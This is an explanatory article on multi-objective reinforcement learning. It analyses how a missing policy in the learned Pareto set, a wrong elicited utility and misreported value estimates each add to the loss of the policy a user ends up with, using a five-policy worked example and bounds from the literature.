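# Loss in the selected policy when both the learned Pareto front and the elicited utility are wrong

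## Choosing one policy from a learned set

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action in each situation) to increase the total reward. The standard form has one reward number per step, but many tasks have conflicting aims. The operator of a hydroelectric reservoir, for example, wants power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, but storing water for irrigation raises the lake and so the flood risk. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each aim. It often produces a set of policies, each a different compromise, and someone picks one to run. In practice, the set is usually incomplete and the picker's estimate of what the user wants is usually somewhat wrong, so the user ends up with a worse policy than the best available. The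 size of this loss depends on how the set is produced and how the policy is picked.

### Value vectors and the Pareto front

The usual model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, which *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) sets out for practitioners. The model consists of sets of states and actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the single-objective case, because it returns a list of numbers, one per objective.

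A policy's value vector v is its expected return on each objective, listed as one vector:

v = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Each r is the list of rewards at one step, and E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy.

Any two policies can be ranked by their values when there is a single objective, but with several objectives, one policy may do better on speed and worse on safety, and their values alone don't determine which is better. Two policies can still be ranked if the value vector of one dominates that of the other, meaning it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable value vectors that no other achievable value vector dominates.

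Röpke (2026), in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, gives an example in which four settings of a traffic signal have the value vectors (−10, 9), (−8, 7), (−12, 7) and (−9, 7.5). The first number is the negative of the average delay in minutes per vehicle, and the second is a safety score out of ten. The setting (−12, 7) is dominated by (−8, 7), which is equally safe and faster. The other three form the Pareto front.

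A value vector measures only what the designers chose to reward. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a grid world in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The treasures lie in both the left and right halves of the map, so policies next to each other on the Pareto front head in opposite directions. If the right half were international waters with hidden risks, a user would care a great deal about the direction, but the value vectors would not show it. The theory of choosing from a learned set takes the objectives as given, so it does not account for the error caused by a missing objective.

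### The utility function

To get from a front to a single policy one needs to know what the user wants. The utility function u expresses this: it turns a value vector into one number, and the user prefers the policy with the higher number. The simplest kind is linear. Each objective i gets a positive weight wᵢ, the weights sum to 1, and

u(v) = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

A linear utility fits when the objectives have prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a mine that yields several minerals, whose market prices per kilo serve as the weights. A much wider family contains every increasing utility, which is any function that goes up when one objective improves and none gets worse. That condition is hard to object to, and it allows preferences that no set of prices can express, such as a dislike of lopsided results.

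Utility can be applied to the expected return, as in the formula above, or to the outcome of each run and then averaged. The two rules agree when utility is linear but can disagree otherwise. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two lotteries. The first scores higher when utility is applied to the expected return (18 against 12.02), and the second scores higher when utility is averaged over runs (19.4 against 19). The analysis below applies utility to the expected return, which suits a policy that runs many times.

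The utility function is often unknown while the agent trains. Sometimes it depends on facts that are not known yet. Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that balances travel time against pollution, where the cost of pollution depends on the price of tradable credits, which changes daily. Sometimes the preference changes. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that should move fast when energy is plentiful and carefully when it is scarce. In other cases, nobody can write the function down. If a new train line would spoil a view, a planner may be unable to put a figure on the lost beauty, and a committee of planners may not agree on one.

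### Learning, selection, execution

When the utility is unknown, there are three phases. In the learning phase, an algorithm produces a set of policies and their value vectors. In the selection phase, someone chooses one policy from the set using an explicit or implicit utility function. In the execution phase, the agent runs that policy. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes these methods for AI systems that serve people with differing values, likewise recommends learning a set of policies and letting stakeholders choose at run time when the utility is unknown, changing or hard to define. It recommends learning a single policy only if the utility is known and fixed.

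The alternative is to settle on weights first and train a single policy. This is sensible for a linear utility that is known and will not change, because the weighted rewards add up to one ordinary reward and standard algorithms apply. Producing a set takes more computation. Some researchers go further and hold that a single reward number is adequate for every task, a view Richard Sutton stated as the "reward hypothesis". Roijers and colleagues grant that a conversion to one number is often possible in principle (one could price the spoiled view by the fall in nearby house prices). They object that it forces people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They note that decision analysts normally present the alternatives before asking for preferences.

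Hayes and colleagues point out that an engineer who wants to double a power plant's average output cannot simply double the weight on power, because outcomes may be far from proportional to the weights. The engineer instead guesses the weights, trains a policy, looks at the result and guesses again. Mone and colleagues describe this trial and error as nearly universal among expert practitioners, and add that a small change in the weights can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining. The search stops at the first acceptable policy, which may be far from the best one. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies on engaging a wet clutch, which must be done quickly and smoothly. The first combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results; the second tried several utility functions and found some policies that were better.

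*A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, Ben Ayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that runs on Pinterest's home feed. It is a simple case because each request involves only one step. For each request and each of 49 possible settings of the ranking weights, a model trained once predicts whether the user will save a Pin and whether the user will be shown a Pin in a related-Pin context. A number α between 0 and 1 sets how much each prediction counts. The engineers sweep α over a grid, estimate from logged traffic how each resulting policy would perform, and discard the dominated ones. Decision makers pick from the rest. When priorities change, they can now be updated by changing α in the configuration, without retraining, whereas manual tuning often took weeks to months.

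Choosing a policy after learning still requires finding out what the user wants. A person can compare five value vectors and pick one, but Hayes and colleagues say that hundreds of policies, or a continuum, require more intricate methods. They mention work that asks the user to compare pairs of outcomes and fits a statistical model of the utility function to the answers. This gives an elicited utility û, an estimate of the true utility u. For linear utilities, the elicited weights are written ŵ.

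### What the set has to contain

A learned set can be much smaller than the whole Pareto front and still serve every user. Roijers and colleagues formalize this as a coverage set. For every utility function in a given family, a coverage set contains a policy that no other achievable policy beats. A narrower family allows a smaller set.

For linear utilities, the relevant set is the convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every choice of weights. It can leave out points of the Pareto front. In Röpke's traffic example, averaging (−10, 9) and (−8, 7) gives (−9, 8), which dominates the setting (−9, 7.5). So for any weights, at least one of the first two settings has a higher linear utility than (−9, 7.5), and leaving out (−9, 7.5) makes no user with a linear utility worse off.

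In the mining example, suppose one site yields only the first mineral, another yields only the second, and a third yields a little of both. An owner who has to keep two groups of clients content may want the third site even if it is not the best choice at any prices. If the agent may use only deterministic policies (those that involve no random choice), it needs a Pareto coverage set to serve every increasing utility function. This set has at least one policy for each value vector on the front.

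The front can also include policies whose action depends on the time step as well as the state, so the search has to cover them. Roijers and colleagues adapt an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). Among policies that always repeat the same action, all three are undominated. But when γ exceeds 0.5, alternating between the first two actions dominates always taking the third. With γ = 0.9, alternating earns about (15.8, 14.2), compared with (10, 10) for always taking the third.

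A mixture policy picks one of several deterministic policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, so its value vector is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of picking each. Roijers and colleagues show that mixtures of policies from a convex coverage set can match or dominate every achievable value vector, so a convex coverage set is enough for any increasing utility when such mixing is allowed. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for tasks scored by their long-run average cost, the best policy for any strictly increasing scalarization can be a mixture of at most K deterministic policies from the Pareto front, where K is the number of objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) reports that maximising linear utilities over all weights reaches every policy on the front when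 policies may be random.

At weights for which a mixture of policies is best, each policy in the mixture is equally good, so a linear optimiser need not return the mixture. Someone has to build it afterwards using the true utility. Mixing also assumes that the user cares about the average over many runs and accepts a random choice of policy. Patients, for example, would probably object to having their medicine chosen at random.

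Röpke notes that the exact Pareto front may be continuous, so that no algorithm can list it, and that even a finite front may take too much computation to find. Many current methods train a network on a sample of utility weights, which it takes as an extra input. The result is an approximation. For linear utilities, its quality can be described using an ε-convex coverage set, a set of policies whose best member falls short of the optimal utility by at most ε for any weights.

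### Five policies

Suppose a robot has two objectives, a task return and a safety return, and five deterministic policies to choose from. The utilities in the table are linear, with weight w₁ on the task return and 1 − w₁ on the safety return.

| Policy | Task return | Safety return | Linear utility | Best when w₁ is between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w₁ | 0 and 0.2 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 9 − 5w₁ | 0.2 and 0.4 |
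| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| D | 9 | 4 | 4 + 5w₁ | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| E | 10 | 0 | 10w₁ | 0.8 and 1 |

No policy dominates another, because each policy in the table has higher task return and lower safety than the one above it. Policy C has utility 7w₁ + 7(1 − w₁) = 7 at every weight. A exceeds 7 only for w₁ below 0.3, B only below 0.4, D only above 0.6 and E only above 0.7. So C is best for w₁ from 0.4 to 0.6, tying with B at 0.4 and with D at 0.6. Each of the five policies is the only best one at some weight, so a convex coverage set must contain them all.

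A user whose true w₁ is 0.5 should get C. If the learning phase missed C, the selection phase cannot return it, even with perfect knowledge of the user's preferences, and the utility lost is the coverage gap. If the learned set is complete but the elicitation wrongly puts w₁ at 0.7, the selection phase returns D instead of C, and the utility lost is a selection loss.

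## Splitting the loss into its sources

A missing policy and a wrong weight can affect the same decision. The user's total loss is then the coverage gap plus the selection loss, for any utility function and learned set. The value vectors in the learned set are a third source of error, because they are estimates and may be wrong.

### Why the two losses add

Call f the policy with the highest true utility on the whole front, b the best policy in the learned set, and s the policy that the selection phase picks. Write u(f), u(b) and u(s) for the true utilities of their value vectors. The user could have had u(f) and gets u(s), so

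total loss = u(f) − u(s)

Subtracting u(b) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged:

total loss = [u(f) − u(b)] + [u(b) − u(s)]

The difference u(f) − u(b) is the coverage gap, and u(b) − u(s) is the selection loss. Neither can be negative, so they can't cancel each other. The coverage gap can't be negative because the learned set contains only achievable policies, and none of those has a higher true utility than f. The same holds for the selection loss because s comes from the learned set and b is the best policy in that set.

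In the five-policy example, suppose the learning phase misses C, the user's true w₁ is 0.45 and the elicited w₁ is 0.55. The last column below is the elicited utility minus the true utility.

| Policy | True utility (w₁ = 0.45) | Elicited utility (w₁ = 0.55) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.50 | 4.50 | −1.00 |
| B | 6.75 | 6.25 | −0.50 |
| C (missing) | 7.00 | 7.00 | 0 |
| D | 6.25 | 6.75 | +0.50 |
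| E | 4.50 | 5.50 | +1.00 |

The selection phase picks D, which has the highest elicited utility of the four available policies. By true utility, the best available policy is B and the best overall is C. The coverage gap is 7.00 − 6.75 = 0.25, the selection loss is 6.75 − 6.25 = 0.50, and the total loss is 0.75.

The selection loss is easier to measure than the coverage gap because it involves only policies that have already been learned. A user can try B and D and discover that B was better. Measuring the coverage gap requires knowing how good the best undiscovered policy is. Researchers can do this on test problems with a known front, but elsewhere they have to rely on bounds.

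Evaluations of learning algorithms often report the coverage gap alone. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) defines the utility loss of a policy set at given weights as the optimal utility minus the best utility in the set. This is the coverage gap for a linear utility. The paper's maximum utility loss is the largest such gap over all weights, for a user who always receives the best policy in the set.

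### A bound with three terms

The selection phase can go wrong because the elicited utility û differs from u, or because the reported value vectors differ from the true ones. It compares policies by their apparent utility a(p), which is û applied to the reported value vector of policy p, and selects the policy s with the highest apparent utility in the learned set.

The selection loss can be written exactly in terms of these quantities:

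u(b) − u(s) = [u(b) − a(b)] + [a(s) − u(s)] − [a(s) − a(b)]

Here u(b) − a(b) is the amount by which the selection phase underrates the best available policy, and a(s) − u(s) is the amount by which it overrates the policy it picks. The difference a(s) − a(b) is the margin by which s appears to beat b. That margin is never negative, so dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger:

selection loss ≤ (underrating of b) + (overrating of s)

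In the example, the selection phase underrates B by 0.50, overrates D by 0.50, and scores D 0.50 above B. The selection loss is 0.50 + 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.50, as before.

It remains to limit how far a(p) can be from u(p). Let η be the largest error in any reported value vector, taking the worst objective. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of u, the most that utility can change per unit change in the value vector, again measured by the largest change on any objective. Replacing a reported vector by the true one then changes u by at most Λη. Let δ be the largest difference between û and u on the reported vectors of the learned set. Together,

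|a(p) − u(p)| ≤ δ + Λη for every policy p in the learned set.

(If δ refers to the true vectors instead, the same inequality holds with the Lipschitz constant of û.) Both the underrating of b and the overrating of s are at most δ + Λη, so

total loss ≤ coverage gap + 2δ + 2Λη

Each factor of 2 arises because a choice compares two policies, and in the worst case the error makes the better one look worse and the worse one look better. For linear utilities whose weights sum to 1, Λ is 1, because a weighted average can't change by more than the largest change in the numbers it averages. If the learned set is an ε-convex coverage set, ε can replace the coverage gap for any linear utility.

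The factor of 2 can't be lowered without further assumptions. Suppose the learned set holds only B and D, the true w₁ is 0.45 and the elicited w₁ is 0.5. Both policies then have an elicited utility of 6.5, but their true utilities are 6.75 for B and 6.25 for D, so δ is 0.25. If D is selected, the user loses 6.75 − 6.25 = 0.50, which equals 2δ.

The bound is often much larger than the actual loss. In the example with C missing, δ is 1.00 and the bound is 0.25 + 2.00 = 2.25, three times the actual loss of 0.75. The largest errors were at A and E, which were never close to being selected. Using only the errors at B and D would reduce the bound to 1.25, but that requires knowing which policies are b and s.

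The terms add because each error can cause a loss without the others. If C is missing and the selection phase uses the true weight of 0.45, the user gets B and loses 0.25. If all five policies are present but the elicited w₁ is 0.65, the user gets D and loses 0.75. A product of the errors would be zero in both cases. The losses are not independent, though, because the size of the selection loss depends on which policies the learning phase found. If it had found C, selecting with the elicited weight of 0.55 would have given the user C and no loss.

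Errors in the utility and in the reported values can also offset each other, although the coverage gap and the selection loss can't. In the example with C missing, if the learning phase overrates B by 0.6 on both objectives, B's apparent utility becomes 6.85, which exceeds D's 6.75, so the user gets B. The bound rises by 1.2, while the actual loss falls from 0.75 to 0.25.

Alegre and colleagues prove a bound with a similar form for a method called generalized policy improvement. In each state, their agent looks at what every learned policy would earn after each possible action, weighted by the user's preferences, and takes the action with the highest figure. The resulting policy is at least as good as any single policy in the set. For any weights w, its shortfall from the optimum is at most

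2/(1 − γ) × (r_max × distance from w to the nearest trained weights + policy error)

Here r_max is the size of the largest reward vector, and the policy error is the largest amount by which any trained policy falls short of the optimum at its own weights. The distance term covers weights with no trained policy, the policy-error term covers imperfect training, and the two again add. With γ = 0.99 the factor in front is 200, so the bound gives little information unless both terms are very small. The bound also assumes that the agent receives the user's actual weights, so it has no counterpart to δ.

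### When the set misreports its own policies

An error in the reported values can cause a loss even if the set is complete and the elicited utility is exact. Suppose all five policies are present, the user's w₁ is 0.5, and the selection phase uses that weight. The learning phase overestimates D by 0.6 on both objectives, so D appears in the list as (9.6, 4.6) instead of its true (9, 4). D's apparent utility is 7.1, so it is selected over C, whose utility is 7.0. D's true utility is 6.5, so the user loses 0.5.

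With this overrating, D's apparent utility is 4.6 + 5w₁, which exceeds 7 when w₁ is above 0.48. So every user with w₁ between 0.48 and 0.6 gets D when C would be better. The loss is 3 − 5w₁, which falls from nearly 0.6 at the lower end to zero at the upper end.

The bound allows a loss of 2Λη = 1.2, and a less favourable pattern of errors reaches it. Suppose the learning phase underestimates B and C by 0.6 on both objectives and overestimates D by 0.6 on both, and the user's w₁ is 0.38. B and D then tie at an apparent utility of 6.5, ahead of C at 6.4. Their true utilities are 7.1 for B and 5.9 for D, so breaking the tie in favour of D gives a loss of 1.2.

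An error of this size can easily arise. If a policy's return has a standard deviation of 6 across episodes, its average over 100 independent episodes has a standard error of 0.6. The learning phase may also estimate returns with a neural network, which adds further error.

Misreporting can also change what the learned set contains. The algorithm Alegre and colleagues describe removes policies that are no longer best for any weights according to its recorded values. Suppose such an algorithm overrates D by 1.2 on both objectives, giving (10.2, 5.2). Then D seems to dominate E, and C seems not to be best at any weight, so the algorithm deletes both. The user with w₁ = 0.5 gets D and loses 0.5, as before. But the loss now comes from a coverage gap, and measuring D more carefully afterwards doesn't bring C back.

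Some errors in the reported values do not change which policy is selected. If a simulator overstates the safety return of every policy by 1, a linear utility rises by the same amount for each policy, so the ranking stays the same. The bound still uses η = 1 for this error, because η depends only on the size of the errors and not on how much they differ between policies.

A nonlinear utility can turn noise that averages to zero into a bias. Consider a user who cares only about the worse of the two returns, so that u(v) = min(v₁, v₂). C has a utility of 7 and D has a utility of 4. Suppose each reported return is independently too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. C's apparent utility is 8 only if both errors are positive, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise it is 6. Its average is 6.5, which is 0.5 too low. D's apparent utility is always its reported safety return,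 which averages 4, so it is unbiased. Noise thus puts balanced policies at a disadvantage, which are the policies such a user wants.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection tends to favour overrated policies even when the estimates are unbiased. A policy can have the highest estimate because it is good, because its estimate was lucky, or both. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis and showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out to be worth less than its estimate.

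Their simplest example has three options whose true values are all zero. Each estimate is the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate exceeds the selected option's true value by 0.85 with three options, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation gives about 2.0 for 30 options and 2.5 for 100. A larger learned set can only reduce the coverage gap or leave it unchanged, but it also creates more chances to select an option because its value was overestimated.

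Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected disappointment is never negative. Let b be the truly best option and s the one with the highest estimate. Then

estimate(s) − true(s) ≥ estimate(s) − true(b) ≥ estimate(b) − true(b)

The left inequality holds because b is at least as good as s, and the right one holds because s has the highest estimate. The right-hand quantity averages zero if the estimates are unbiased, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

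Disappointment is different from selection loss. Disappointment compares the chosen policy with its own estimate, and selection loss compares it with the best policy available. In the example with three equal options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the selection loss is always zero, because every choice is equally good. Ben-Haim's inequalities also connect the two. The selection loss can be written as

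true(b) − true(s) = [estimate(s) − true(s)] − [estimate(s) − true(b)]

The proof shows that estimate(s) − true(b) is at least zero on average. So with unbiased estimates, the expected selection loss is at most the expected disappointment.

Smith and Winkler also let the true values differ, setting them at −Δ, 0 and Δ. Their published disappointment figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, and their 2007 correction replaced them. At Δ = 1, for example, the correction changed the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54. The last column below is calculated from the rest of the table. A wrong choice loses between Δ and 2Δ, and the expected loss can't exceed the expected disappointment.

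| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option | Expected selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.06 to 0.07 |

The selection loss is small when the options are nearly equal, because a mistake loses little, and when they are far apart, because mistakes are rare. It is largest when the differences between options are about as large as the noise. In a learned set with many closely spaced policies, most choices are between nearly equal options, so the selection loss is mostly small. Users will often get a policy that performs worse than its reported figures, but the neighbouring policies would have been hardly better.

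These figures assume independent errors. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share components, and illustrate the effect with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If the errors always match, this happens only 50% of the time, and the winner's estimate is correct on average. Policies evaluated in the same simulator probably share some of their errors, which would weaken the optimizer's curse. Negatively correlated errors strengthen it.

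To correct for the optimizer's curse, Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, so that noisier estimates move further towards the prior. Suppose the prior expectation of utility is 6 for every policy and w₁ is 0.5. If D's estimate of 7.1 is noisy and keeps half its distance from the prior, it becomes 6.55. If C's estimate of 7.0 is more precise and keeps nine tenths, it becomes 6.9, and C is selected. When all the estimates are equally noisy, moving them towards a common prior keeps their order, so the user gets a less biased forecast but the same policy.

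Ben-Haim objects that the method needs probability distributions that the decision maker may have no way to obtain. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) describes a recent method of this kind for production systems. In simulations and evaluations at Meta, it reduced bias more than existing methods did and gave more reliable confidence intervals, even when its modelling assumptions were substantially wrong. A simpler check is to run the chosen policy on fresh episodes, whose average return is an unbiased estimate of what the user will get because they played no part in the choice.

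### Policies that do not deliver what the user requested

Some networks take the user's weights or a desired return as an extra input, instead of picking from a stored list of policies. The policy the network produces can differ from what the user asked for.

Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022), in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, train such a network on desired returns. After each episode, the method records four things for each time step: the state, the number of steps left, the return collected from that point on, and the action taken. The network learns to predict the action from the other three. To run it, the user enters a desired return and a desired number of steps, and the network outputs the actions it predicts will achieve that return in that many steps.

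The policy may not achieve the requested return. In the five-policy example, a user could request (9, 9), which no policy attains, and the network would still output an action in every state. If the environment is random, an episode's recorded return depends partly on luck, so a lucky episode can look like a better compromise than any policy achieves on average. Someone who requests the most attractive recorded returns therefore faces the optimizer's curse.

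*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for networks that take weights as input, the standard metrics can hide the problem completely. Hypervolume, the most commonly reported metric, measures how much of the space of possible returns the learned set dominates. Expected utility takes the best utility in the set for each weight vector and averages it over all weights. Neither metric depends on which input weights produced which policy, so an agent that ignores the user's preference can still score well.

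The five-policy example shows how large the difference can be. A network with five settings could learn all five policies but attach them to the settings in reverse order.

| Setting (w₁) | Best policy | Policy delivered | Best utility | Utility delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | E | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | B | D | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | C | C | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.7 | D | B | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | E | A | 9.0 | 1.0 |

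The expected-utility metric, averaged over these five weights, is 8.0. Users who enter their true weights receive 4.0 on average. The hypervolume is the same as for a perfect network, and the coverage gap is zero at every weight, so the whole loss is selection loss. Measuring what each setting delivers would remove this loss, because a user with w₁ = 0.1 could then look up the setting that yields A.

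De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose detecting such failures by measuring controllability, the degree to which changing the weights changes the behaviour as intended. For each objective, they compute the rank correlation between its weight and the agent's return on it. The reversed network would score −1 on both objectives, and a correctly ordered one would score +1.

A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee a small loss, though. Suppose a network's returns always move in the right direction as w₁ increases, but only from (6.7, 7.1) at w₁ = 0.1 to (7.2, 6.6) at w₁ = 0.9. Its rank correlation is +1, but the user with w₁ = 0.1 receives a utility of 7.06, when A would give 9. No setting produces anything close to A, so this loss is a coverage gap.

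Training can narrow the range of behaviour in this way. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a common technique that replaces the preference requested during an episode with the trade-off the agent achieved. In one example, a simulated hopping robot falls within a few dozen steps. Such short episodes always produce similar trade-offs, so after many of them the network that estimates returns has been trained on a narrow cluster of preferences and little of the range that users might request.

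Another cause is how the training signals for different objectives combine. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes most failures of preference-conditioned policies to merging the objectives into one number too early in each update. An action that helps one objective and hurts another then produces signals that partly cancel. In the paper's diagnostics, 50–65% of the signal's magnitude cancelled at every update, and the updates for pairs of objectives conflicted in 30–55% of training steps. These figures support the paper's diagnosis, but they don't measure the difference between the requested and the delivered return, which determines η.

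*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) studies a smooth nonlinear utility in problems small enough to list every state. It proves that, under mild conditions, each preference has exactly one best return vector, and that this vector changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the preference. A network therefore has a well-defined and continuous target to learn, though a trained network can still miss it. With the five deterministic policies and a linear utility, by contrast, the best vector jumps from (7, 7) to (9, 4) as w₁ passes 0.6.

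### Values estimated from logged data

Running every candidate policy may be too expensive or too risky, so engineers often estimate a policy's value from data collected by an older one, as in Pinterest's system. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Multi-Objective Optimization* (Alizadeh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) analyses this for single-step tasks. The usual estimate multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action, divided by the old policy's, and averages the results. If the old policy rarely took the actions that the new one prefers, a few logged rewards get very large multipliers and the estimate is unreliable. The errors in the estimated values can therefore vary a great deal between policies, and they tend to be largest for the policies most unlike the old one.

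They prove the inequality used above in a general form. If someone chooses an option by maximising an estimate, its shortfall from the best option is at most the estimate's error at the best option plus its error at the chosen one. The error at the chosen option is the problem, because maximising favours options whose estimates are far too high. They give the example of a policy whose estimated value is close to the maximum of 1 but whose margin of error is also close to 1, so almost nothing is known about its true value.

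Their remedy is pessimism. For each policy p, compute a margin c(p) that is very likely to exceed the error, and choose the policy with the highest value of a(p) − c(p). If the margins hold, then for the chosen policy s and the best available policy b,

u(s) ≥ a(s) − c(s) ≥ a(b) − c(b) ≥ u(b) − 2c(b)

The selection loss is at most 2c(b), twice the best policy's margin, so a badly overrated policy with a large margin no longer affects the bound. In the example with D overrated, suppose D's margin is 0.7 and C's is 0.1. The pessimistic values are then 6.4 for D and 6.9 for C, so C is selected.

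Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on standard benchmark problems that they adapted to logged data. The old policy acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise took actions that no other action dominated. They optimised sets of ten policies on up to 30,000 logged interactions, using either the pessimistic or the ordinary estimate, and compared the true hypervolumes. The pessimistic estimate gave consistently better results on the problems they show, but its advantage shrank as the old policy became more random. A fully random policy tries all actions equally often, so the margins are similar for every policy, and subtracting the same amount from every estimate does not change the ranking.

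These results support the theory less than they may seem to. The experiments set the margin width to 0.2, but the paper's formula requires about 2.7 on the same scale for 95% confidence in a single estimate. The formula gives no guarantee at 0.2, so the gains show that a mild penalty on uncertain policies works in practice but don't confirm the bound. The experiments also measure the quality of a whole set of policies in simulation, and no user chooses a policy from it.

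Pessimism can also cause a loss when the best policy is poorly measured. Suppose w₁ is 0.5 and every reported value is exactly right, but C's margin is 0.7 because the old policy rarely behaved like C, while the other four policies have margins of 0.1. C's pessimistic value is 6.3, and B and D both have 6.4, so the user gets B or D and loses 0.5 relative to C.

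## Guarantees of approximate coverage for linear utilities

For linear utilities, a learning algorithm can limit the coverage gap for every user at once without finding the whole front.

### What an ε-convex coverage set guarantees

Write best(w) for the highest linear utility that any achievable policy reaches at weights w, and learned(w) for the highest that a policy in the learned set reaches. The coverage gap at w is the difference between them. A set is an ε-convex coverage set if

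best(w) − learned(w) ≤ ε for every weight vector w

Equivalently, the set's maximum utility loss is at most ε. With ε = 0, it is an ordinary convex coverage set.

The definition guarantees that the set contains a good policy, but not that the user gets it. In the five-policy example without C, a user with w₁ = 0.5 can get a utility of 6.5 from B or D, which is 0.5 less than from C. If wrong weights lead the selection phase to give this user E, the loss is 2, even though the set is still a 0.5-convex coverage set.

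Because ε describes the loss of the worst-served user, most users can lose much less. Without C, the gap is zero when w₁ ≤ 0.4 or w₁ ≥ 0.6, and it averages 0.05 over all values of w₁, a tenth of its maximum. An evaluation that reports only average utility would hardly show that C is missing.

### Why the largest gap lies at a corner weight

There are infinitely many weight vectors, but the largest gap always occurs at one of a finite number of them. These are the corner weights, at which two or more learned policies tie for best, together with the extreme weights that put everything on one objective. Without C, the example has five:

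| w₁ | Best learned policy | learned(w) | best(w) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | A and B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | B and D | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | D and E | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | E | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The maximum utility loss is therefore 0.5.

Checking the corner weights is enough because the gap between best(w) and learned(w) is largest at one of them. With two objectives, each policy's utility is a straight line in w₁. A single learned policy is best between two neighbouring corner weights, so learned(w) is straight there. The curve best(w) is the maximum of all the achievable lines, so it is convex. The gap best(w) − learned(w) is therefore convex between neighbouring corners, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. With more objectives, the intervals become polytopes of weights, and the largest gap is at one of their vertices.

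The theorem appears in Diederik Roijers's 2016 doctoral thesis, *Multi-objective decision-theoretic planning*. It requires linear utilities, since otherwise the lines would not be straight. It does not give the size of the gap, because best(w) is unknown until someone trains a policy at that corner.

### Linear support

Linear support methods use the corner weights to choose the next weight to train at. They start by training at one or more extreme weights. They then compute the corner weights of the policies found so far, train a policy at the most promising corner, add it to the set, and repeat.

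Optimistic linear support, the method in Roijers's thesis, ranks the corners by the largest possible gain at each. Since best(w) is convex, between two weights where its value is known it can't rise above the straight line joining those values. Suppose the algorithm has found A at w₁ = 0, with utility 10, and C at w₁ = 0.5, with utility 7. At w₁ = 0.3, the corner where A and C tie at 7, the line is at 8.2, so the gap is at most 1.2. The actual gap is 0.5, because B reaches 7.5 there.

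Here is a full run on the five policies, always training at the corner with the largest possible gap:

| Training run | Trained at w₁ | New policy | Largest possible gap afterwards | Actual largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | E and A | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | C | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | B | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.7 | D | 0.33 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.2 and 0.8 | none | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.4 and 0.6 | none | 0 | 0 |

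The first five runs find every policy, and confirming that none is missing takes four more. A designer who accepts a loss of 0.33 can stop after run 5.

Accepting a small loss can save a lot of computation. Roijers et al. (2015), in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Faster Multi-Objective Coordination*, found that a linear support method for teams of cooperating agents could compute an ε-approximate set in a fraction of the time. The solver can also be approximate. *Bounded approximations for linear multi-objective planning under uncertainty* proposes approximate optimistic linear support, which builds a complete set of ε-optimal plans step by step.

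### Generalized policy improvement

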